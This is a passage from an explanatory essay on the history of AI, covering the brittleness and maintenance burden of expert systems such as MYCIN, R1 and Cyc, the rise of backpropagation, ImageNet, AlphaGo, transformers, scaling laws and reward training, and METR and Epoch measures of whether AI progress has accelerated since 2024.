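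The fault went deeper than a missing rule about cholera. McCarthy examined MYCIN's ontology, the set of things it could have information about. It included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. In the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy added that MYCIN could not predict the effect of a treatment, so nobody could ask it when a patient might go home or what harm penicillin might do. To get cholera right for the right reason, a program would have to represent two processes going on at once, with the antibiotic killing the bacteria while the loss of fluid killed the patient. McCarthy regarded a convenient way of expressing such knowledge as a major unsolved problem. (It was a relative of the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.)

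Doctors answered many questions from MYCIN about each patient, but the program had no way to refer to patients in general and never compared the infections of two of them. This made it difficult to modify the program to learn from its own cases. It also could not take in new medical knowledge from outside. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and if a doctor typed in a bacterium that was not in the program, it printed "unrecognized response".

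The cholera case is limited evidence against MYCIN, because cholera is an intestinal infection, outside the program's domain, and McCarthy himself expected the doctor to notice the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for a treatment. He said it was unclear whether MYCIN needed common sense, since the physician was supposed to supply it. Similarly, in R1's early years, a human supervisor checked its diagrams before anyone built the machine. These programs were still useful, but their brittleness meant that someone had to watch them, which limited how much work they could take over.

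### Why more rules did not help

The obvious cure was to keep adding rules until the program had one for every case, but experts could not simply recite the rules they used. McDermott showed them what R1 had done with an order and let them object. A single objection often brought out several rules that the expert had never thought to mention. For two parts of the task, the experts swore that they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as ordinary fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and he later had to replace the procedures with rules.

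Rules also affect one another. When two of R1's rules fitted the situation, and one took account of all the facts the other did and more, the program applied the more specific rule. This is a sensible way to handle special cases, but it means that a new rule can override an old one that nobody has changed. The number of pairs that might interact grows roughly as the square of the number of rules. With *n* rules it is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 31,125 pairs for 250 rules and more than 19 million for 6,200. These figures are upper limits, because R1's rules were grouped by subtask and most pairs never interact, but a person changing a rule still has to know which pairs do.

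Early experience at Digital suggested that the problem was manageable. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program, which piecemeal additions had made convoluted, and cut it to about 500 rules. By December it had grown to 850 rules and gained several new abilities, which McDermott said had required almost no change to the existing rules. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, put it at 2,500 rules a few years later. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counted 6,200, about half of which changed every year. They judged the program's performance satisfactory but found it increasingly difficult to change. Digital was by then developing a new rule language, RIME, to make the program's successor easier to maintain.

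Much of this work was needed because Digital kept bringing out new products, not because the rules were defective. Wright (1993) cites the company's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of R1's product knowledge changed each year. Wright thought the system's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid. The first maintenance group was to have 12 people, and its engineers needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for such staff. Polit, who worked at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. R1 evidently saved enough money to justify that cost, but a program that saved less might not.

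Everyday knowledge, unlike a product list, is open-ended, because its rules have exceptions and those exceptions have exceptions. McCarthy observed under the heading *Common Sense Reasoning* that birds can fly, but that penguins, ostriches and birds with certain feathers removed can't, and that more cases may always turn up. Ordinary logic handles this badly because it is monotonic, which means that adding a fact can support new conclusions but never invalidate earlier ones. People often drop a conclusion when they learn something new. If you learn that someone has a car, you may think of asking them for a lift, then drop the idea when you hear that the car is being repaired.

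McCarthy had developed a remedy called circumscription, which in effect lets a program assume that there are no exceptions beyond those its information supports. Programmers can then add new exceptions without changing the existing statements, but somebody still has to supply those exceptions.

He also doubted that production rules were the right form for such knowledge. Most people know that colliding objects often make a noise. They can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or work out that a burglar who steps on the gravel will set the dog barking. A production rule contains a fact only as part of a particular procedure, so each use would need its own rule.

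A program that learnt from experience would have spared its builders much of this work. McCarthy called the existing methods of changing programs "education by brain surgery". He thought a program that learns must first be able to represent the change it needs to make, and that a small change in behaviour should correspond to a small change in the representation.

### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, working at a research consortium of American computer companies in Texas, began the most direct attempt to fix expert systems. He set out to write down common sense in one shared store, called Cyc, that other programs could use when their specialist rules ran out. He and his colleagues presented it as an answer both to brittleness and to the effort of acquiring knowledge. They wanted to record the facts an encyclopaedia leaves out because every reader knows them, such as that dead people stay dead.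 Lenat expected that after enough entries by hand, Cyc would understand text well enough to learn much of the rest by reading.

By 1995, by Lenat's own count, the project had taken about a hundred person-years, and its staff had entered roughly a million statements by hand, covering some hundred thousand concepts. The team could not keep such a large collection free of contradictions, because a statement that is true in a novel or in ordinary talk may be false in physics. They therefore divided it into "microtheories", contexts that only had to be internally consistent. This made the collection workable, but a program then had to determine which context applied.

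Cyc found some paying customers, and the company that took it over was still developing it decades later. But it never became able to acquire most of its knowledge by reading instead of through manual entry, and other expert systems did not rely on it as Lenat had hoped. Outsiders could not easily judge what it could do, because its owners published few results on tests also used for other systems. Its defenders could always say that it needed more entries, but after so much effort it was up to them to show that the remaining work was shrinking.

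### The public bets and the Lisp machines

Governments also invested. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, spent more than 50 billion yen over ten years on parallel computers designed for logical inference. Its planners aimed for between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, and the last machines reached roughly that speed. They did not deliver the easy conversation and expert reasoning that the early publicity had promised. This is understandable if the earlier explanation of expert systems' failures is right, because slow computation did not cause MYCIN's errors in treating cholera.

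The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme of about a billion dollars over a decade. It tied research to three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The programme paid for much useful computing research, but its managers had assumed that the components would improve on schedule and then fit together. From 1987, new leadership at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which ran the programme, sharply cut AI funding.

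The market for Lisp machines collapsed at about the same time. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers because it does much of its checking while the program is running. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold workstations with unusually good programming tools and hardware designed to do this checking quickly. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo had far more buyers, and Senator explains that the specialised machines could not keep up with them. Lisp Machines Incorporated went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

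The collapse of the Lisp machine market is weak evidence of a technical stall, although people often describe it as part of the failure of expert systems. Customers had found cheaper computers for the same programs. R1 never depended on a Lisp machine. In August 1980 Digital moved it to one of its own ordinary computers, where an average order took about 15 minutes of processing. Charles Forgy, who had designed R1's rule language, was already rewriting the underlying software in a conventional programming language, and timing studies suggested this would cut the time to about a minute and a half.

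### What survived

Some companies sold expert-system "shells", which were inference engines without any rules. One example was EMYCIN, the general scheme in which MYCIN's rules were written. Most of the cost of an expert system lay in the knowledge, so a customer who bought an empty shell still had most of the work to do. Buyers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their business. Senator names the four best-known vendors, Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and Intellicorp, and none of them exists today.

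Many of the systems that companies started never went into daily use either. In 1987, during the boom, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal's *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* described its system as one of very few rule-based expert systems to have become operational. The system turned astronomers' descriptions of the observations they wanted into the detailed parameters that planners needed. Some successful programs had less effect than their builders expected because they handled only a small part of someone's job. Senator gives diagnosis as an example, since doctors spend most of their time on other things.

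Yet useful systems kept appearing after enthusiasm faded. A conference that accepted only AI applications already in use began in 1989, and in 1994, in the middle of the AI winter, five of its 16 papers had "expert" in their titles. Inference Corporation's software influenced CLIPS, a rule-based tool that NASA developed in the mid-1980s. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products, which suited large organisations better than a separate expert system. For example, several agents may handle one airline reservation over several days, so the shared record matters most, and the rules are more useful inside the database that keeps it.

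Expert systems became an ordinary part of software, so "failure" is too strong a word for the technique. The word does fit the vendors and the larger hope that a program could acquire broad competence if people wrote down enough of what experts know. R1 was still doing its job at Digital when its rules had become hard to change, but each extension required more human work, and its work there did not make the next expert system much cheaper to build.

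## How did learning systems get past the earlier stalls?

Expert systems grew only as fast as people could write rules. Samuel's checkers program learned, but could only reweight features that people had given it. The methods behind today's systems got past both limits by learning features from data. Making this work on a large scale took about forty years, and the new methods also stalled for part of that time.

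### Hidden units and backpropagation

A single layer of trainable weights can't compute exclusive-or, but two layers can. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, gives an example. Both inputs feed two hidden units (units between the input and the output) through weights of 1. Unit A passes on the sum of the inputs. Unit B subtracts 1 from that sum and passes on the result, or 0 if it is negative. The weights from A and B to the output are 1 and −2.

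| Inputs | A | B | Output = A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert knew that such weights exist, but finding them by training was difficult because a training example gives the right output but not the right behaviour for the hidden units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised a solution called backpropagation, though several other researchers had found versions of it independently. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and moving back through the layers.

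Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. A perceptron's unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and provides no guide for training. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used an S-shaped curve, whose slope at an output of *y* is *y*(1 − *y*). Suppose the output unit gives 0.6 and the right answer is 1. Its error signal is the shortfall times the slope, or 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.096. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 has a slope of 0.25. If it feeds the output unit through a weight of 2, its error signal is 0.096 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.048. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the input that came through it. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one.

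This procedure can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's longer chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, reports training networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times and getting stuck only twice. One successful run still needed 558 passes through only four cases. The networks also learnt parity for up to eight inputs. This doesn't contradict Minsky and Papert's theorem, since every hidden unit could receive all the inputs, as the theorem requires.

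Another of their experiments mattered more for later work. It used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, which together yield 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunt is. The network had a separate input unit for each person, so nothing in the input indicated nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the facts, it got the other four right. One hidden unit had come to separate the English from the Italians, another coded for generation, and another for the branch of the family. Four facts are a very small test, but the network had invented useful features. The inability to do so was the one defect on which Samuel had reported no progress in 1967.

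### The stall of the 1990s

The first prominent application was reading handwritten digits. Bell Labs began this work in the mid-1980s with data from the US Postal Service, and Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* reports that the technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Yet neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

One obstacle to training deep networks was the vanishing-gradient problem. The S-shaped curve is never steeper than 0.25, so if the weights are around 1, each layer cuts the error signal to a quarter or less. After ten layers the signal is below a millionth of its original size, and the early layers barely learn. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) explains that the signal also fades when units' outputs are near 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat.

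Data and computing power were also scarce. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar calculate that, under the classical theory of learning, guaranteeing good results from a network of 10,000 weights would require roughly 32 million labelled examples, far more than anyone had in the 1980s. In Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Geoffrey Hinton recalls that other methods were easier for a novice and did as well or better on many problems. One was the support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between two classes of examples. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 AI course at Princeton that left its writer thinking neural networks had become a backwater.

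Unlike the earlier stalls, this one ended when researchers returned to much the same method on a larger scale. *Deep Feedforward Networks* attributes most of the improvement between 1986 and 2015 to larger datasets and networks, with a few changes in technique. The lack of progress in neural networks in 2000 therefore did not mean that the approach was exhausted.

### ImageNet

ImageNet was a collection of millions of hand-labelled photographs. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. Programs could offer five guesses for each test picture, and an error meant that none matched the label. The best entry of 2011 had an error rate of 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the neural network now known as AlexNet and got 15.3 per cent, while the next best team got 26.2. The winning figure came from averaging several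 networks, but even a single one had an error rate of about 18 per cent.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so it doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each part of the picture. Its units used the same flat-then-straight response as hidden unit B above. The slope of that response is 1 whenever the unit is on, so the error signal fades much less.

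AlexNet had about 60 million weights. By the classical estimate, it needed about 190 billion pictures, but 1.2 million were enough when the team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies and randomly switched off units to discourage memorization. Graphics processors made the experiment practical. They were designed for video games, which require the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and training a neural network is mostly arithmetic of that kind. Two gaming cards trained AlexNet in five to six days.

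Credit for the breakthrough is disputed. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) says that most computer-vision researchers had given up on convolutional networks until 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that such networks, already running on graphics processors, had won a traffic-sign contest in 2011, making half as many errors as people. If so, the change was less sudden than it appears from the ImageNet scores, although recognizing traffic signs is a much narrower task.

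In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the error to 3.57 per cent with networks of up to 152 layers. They added each block's input to its output, which gives the error signal a path back that avoids the repeated shrinking. Depth was largely no longer an obstacle. But people still had to label every training picture, and the network could only assign one of the 1,000 labels.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

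Deep Blue dealt with the combinatorial explosion in chess by combining the speed of 480 purpose-built chess chips with a great deal of human knowledge. Like Samuel's program, it scored positions with a weighted sum of features, but on a much larger scale. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built it, wrote in 2002 that its scoring function recognised about 8,000 features of a position. They set most of the values by hand, and grandmasters helped with the openings.

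The same approach did not work for Go. A player has about 250 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead gives 3.9 billion lines of play (250⁴), compared with 1.5 million in chess. Worse, nobody could write a good scoring function. All the stones are alike, and a group's strength may depend on stones on the other side of the board.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learnt to judge moves and positions with convolutional networks like those used for pictures. Its policy network assigned a probability to each legal move. The developers first trained it on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human player's move 57 per cent of the time, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. A value network learnt from the outcomes of such games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, the search mostly explored moves that the policy network rated highly,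 and used the value network to score positions without playing them out to the end. If the search considered only five moves at each turn, looking four half-moves ahead would take 625 lines, compared with 3.9 billion if it considered every legal move.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. In an earlier match against the European champion, it had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, though it still ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo came much closer than Deep Blue to what Dreyfus said human players do, which is to zero in on promising moves before working through the possibilities one by one.

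The combinatorial explosion remained, but AlphaGo avoided most of it by guessing well which moves to consider. In the game it lost, Lee played a move that the program had given about a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played, according to DeepMind, and AlphaGo soon fell behind. AlphaGo also depended on two convenient features of games. The rules allow a program to simulate any move perfectly, and, as Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* points out for video games, a program can measure the score automatically.

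### Predicting the next word

The idea of learning language by prediction is older than the neural networks that now do it. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM gave up on encoding linguistic knowledge for speech recognition and instead counted how often words followed one another. According to *Between the Booms*, much of their text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe took a night to process each sentence.

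Counting word sequences also has a combinatorial problem. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has 25 million possible pairs and 125 billion triples, so most sequences never occur in the training text. A neural network can do better because it learns to represent similar words by similar patterns of activity, as the family-tree network did with people, so what it learns about one word also applies to words like it.

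Training a network to predict the next word needs no human labels, because the text contains the answers. Almost any text can therefore be used for training, without the labelling that had limited ImageNet. If the network gave the actual next word a probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

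The language networks of the early 2010s read one word at a time and carried a summary forward. Information about an early word could be lost at any later step, and the error signal used in training weakened as it passed back through those steps. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by researchers at Google, introduced the transformer. For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with the key of each earlier word to get a score *s*, and turns each score into a weight by dividing e^*s* by the sum of e^*s* for all the scores. With two earlier words that score 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network then adds up the values in those proportions and passes the result to the next layer.

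The network can therefore use a distant word as easily as a neighbouring one. It can also process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors. However, it compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the comparisons.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was a transformer with 175 billion weights, trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments. Its developers gave it tasks by writing them into the prompt, without changing the weights. For example, if they wrote a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, GPT-3 would continue the pattern. The General Problem Solver had needed people to set out the actions and differences for each new problem, but GPT-3 often needed only a few examples.

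The likely reason is that text contains so many tasks, including translations, questions with answers, sums and computer programs. A network that predicts them well has to learn some of what it takes to produce them. But GPT-3 learned this unevenly. Given some worked examples, it got two-digit additions right every time, three-digit ones about 80 per cent of the time, and five-digit ones only 9 per cent of the time. Someone who understood how to add would slow down on longer numbers and make a few more mistakes, but their accuracy would not fall that far.

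### The scaling law

Also in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computation. If *C* is the amount of computation in training and *C*₀ is a constant, then

loss = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05,

provided that the developers divide the computation sensibly between a larger model and more text. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11 per cent reduction. A model with a loss of 2.0, which typically gives the right word a probability of 13.5 per cent, would improve to 1.78, or 16.8 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

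These returns diminish steeply but predictably, and the predictability was new. In the blocks world, a small demonstration had misled people about what would happen at larger scales. With language models, developers could fit a curve to the results of cheap experiments and estimate the loss of a model that would cost millions to train. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar describe this as a change from hard walls to smooth curves.

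The law was fitted to experimental results, though, and other researchers soon revised it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion words and word fragments. It outperformed a 280-billion-weight model trained with about the same amount of computation. Later formulas also include a floor below which the loss can't fall, because human writing isn't fully predictable. Nobody can tell from the loss whether a model will add five-digit numbers correctly.

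### Training on reward

A model that predicts text uses about the same amount of computation for each word, however hard the question, and it imitates solutions in which people have left out steps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave one large model a few examples with the working written out. The model then wrote out its own working and used it to reach an answer, and its score on school word problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent.

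Reasoning models learn this trick by trial and error. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. Its program sampled a group of attempts at each problem and automatically checked the final answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the words of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores.

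At this stage, DeepSeek trained one version without worked solutions to copy. During training, its success rate on the AIME, a selective American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and its written reasoning grew from hundreds of word fragments to thousands. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74 per cent on the same contest, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Reward training thus let a model use more computation on harder problems and improve on the solutions it had read, much as self-play had done for AlphaGo.

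It is less clear how much new ability the training creates. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reward-trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had a few attempts per problem, but that the original models solved as many or more when given hundreds. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied the same year that much longer training had produced solutions to some problems that the original model never solved. Either way, reliability matters to anyone who can't check hundreds of answers. The more serious limitation is that the method works best where a program can check the answer, which is easy for a sum or software with tests, but not for a business plan.

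### Sutton's argument

In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of learning by reward, argued that the methods that work best in the long run are general ones that keep improving with more computation. He named two, search and learning. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, he reasoned, far more of it becomes available over any period much longer than a research project. Researchers who build in their own knowledge of a problem get quick gains that later level off, and their elaborate designs make it harder to use the extra computation. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

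Speech recognition and Go both fit Sutton's argument well. Jelinek is supposed to have joked that his speech system improved whenever he fired a linguist. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. Chess fits less well, because Deep Blue relied on 8,000 features designed by people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that the vision networks also relied on human ingenuity, since people had designed convolution to exploit the fact that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton had granted that modern networks keep convolution, but thought it very little compared with what earlier vision researchers had built in.

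Language models strengthen the objection, because people put knowledge back into them at several points. To train GPT-3, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, using a program that favoured pages resembling text its staff considered good. Training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered web text. In 2022 OpenAI also had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank the ones its models produced, then trained on their preferences. People preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

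The harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts, can matter as much. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software bugs. It fixed 11 per cent of them with an ordinary command line and 18 per cent with commands the researchers had designed for it.

Sutton's argument still holds in a narrower form. The people who filtered GPT-3's training text used one general judgement of quality for every subject, whereas the builders of MYCIN and R1 had to write down facts about medicine and computer orders. But the text itself was full of human knowledge, so GPT-3 depends far more on that knowledge than AlphaGo Zero does. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said it was an open question whether language models illustrate his lesson, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

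Reward training and harnesses are also closer to the old way of working than the filter is, because someone has to find problems with checkable answers in each field or design tools for each kind of job. A model trained to solve mathematics problems carries some of its skill into other subjects, which is an advantage over R1, but where that skill doesn't transfer, people have to do the work again for the next field.

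## Is the recent rise a break from the long-run trend?

Researchers in each wave of AI measured progress differently, by theorems proved, checkers games won, computer orders completed or photographs labelled, so no single measure runs from the Logic Theorist to today's reasoning models. Two newer scales, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, come closest to one for language models, and both show progress about twice as fast since 2024 as before. But both cover only the present wave, so they can't show how its pace compares with that of earlier waves.

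### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They recorded how long skilled people took over a set of software and research tasks, which ranged from one second to 16 hours according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Then they gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models in a harness that lets them act over many steps. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the predicted chance that the model succeeds is

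1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The chance is 50 per cent when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

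The choice of a 50 per cent success rate greatly affects the horizon. On the original set of tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Both figures come from one curve, with *b* at about 0.58. The same curve gives 90 per cent success on tasks of about seven minutes and 99 per cent on tasks of about seven seconds. The last figure is only an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

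The required success rate can also change the apparent trend. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 at 50% ran from under two hours to 21 hours, which was too wide to call that autumn either a leap or a stall. Over longer periods, the two horizons have grown at similar rates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described agents as reliable on some half-hour coding tasks, compared with tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier. Models look much less capable at the stricter success rate, but they are still improving quickly.

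In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated how long the horizon takes to double:

| Models released | Original tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The top right figure uses the old estimates for pre-2023 models.) A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. Progress has sped up on both sets of tasks, but the size of the acceleration is less certain. Switching to the newer tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which steepened the trend line even though the models had not changed.

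Human time may also be an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at 60 minutes in early 2025, so it probably accounts for some of the acceleration. It can't account for all of it, because the horizon also rose beyond that range, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5 on the newer tasks, doubling about every 113 days.

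METR then ran short of tasks that models often fail, which it needs to locate the point where success falls to 50 per cent. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

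### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, built its index to join many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It then chooses these numbers so that the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually got. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because some models have taken both old and new benchmarks, Epoch can compare an early model with a recent one even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

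On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 five months after April 2024, so the change fits the arrival of reward training fairly well. The exact month deserves little weight, because a line fitted with one bend must place it at some month even if the rate changed gradually. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The public record thus shows one acceleration followed by two years of steady progress. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose only slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют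 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such comparisons. He argues that saying progress has sped up requires a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, and that AI has no such scale. The two measures here illustrate his point. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. A steady rise of 14 points a year on Epoch's index would then correspond to 2.8 doublings a year, or about a sevenfold annual increase in the time horizon. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends on which measure one plots. The bend around 2024 is better supported, since it appears in both Epoch's points and METR's doubling times,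 but the two measures are not independent, because they test many of the same models on similar kinds of work.

AI progress may have accelerated a second time inside one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there in 2026 and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.9 times from Anthropic's own index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline period begins just before the acceleration Epoch found, so this speedup would come on top of that one. Outsiders can't check the result, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*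 that the unreleased models show more than a step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, though the public models alone could be read that way. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which would raise its own rate without speeding up the frontier.

### What the longer series show

Chess offers a much longer record, in which AI Impacts found no jump worth ten years of progress. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, logical satisfiability, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Across the six domains, better algorithms had contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware. The data were noisy, but improvement came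 mostly in small increments and was fairly smooth over periods of years.

Technological progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps. In a 2020 study, AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for such jumps and found ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They include the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to minutes.

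Nothing in the record of language models resembles these jumps. At METR's rate for 2019 to 2025, ten years of progress would be almost 19 doublings, or a factor of about 400,000, and no single release has come close to that. METR and Epoch have measured a faster rate of progress since 2024. If it lasts, it could matter as much as a jump, but it is a different kind of change, and we can learn little about it from the chess record because AI Impacts was looking for jumps there too.

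An Our World in Data chart covering two decades is good evidence that AI systems now match human scores on new tests sooner, but poor evidence about the pace of the underlying progress. For each test, the chart sets the first AI system's score at −100 and the human score at 0. Systems took many years to match the human score in handwriting and speech recognition, but only a year or two on some reading tests from the late 2010s. This makes progress seem to speed up, but the starting point depends on when researchers introduced the test. They wrote the reading tests when language systems were already fairly good, so those systems had less far to go.

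### How steady progress can look sudden

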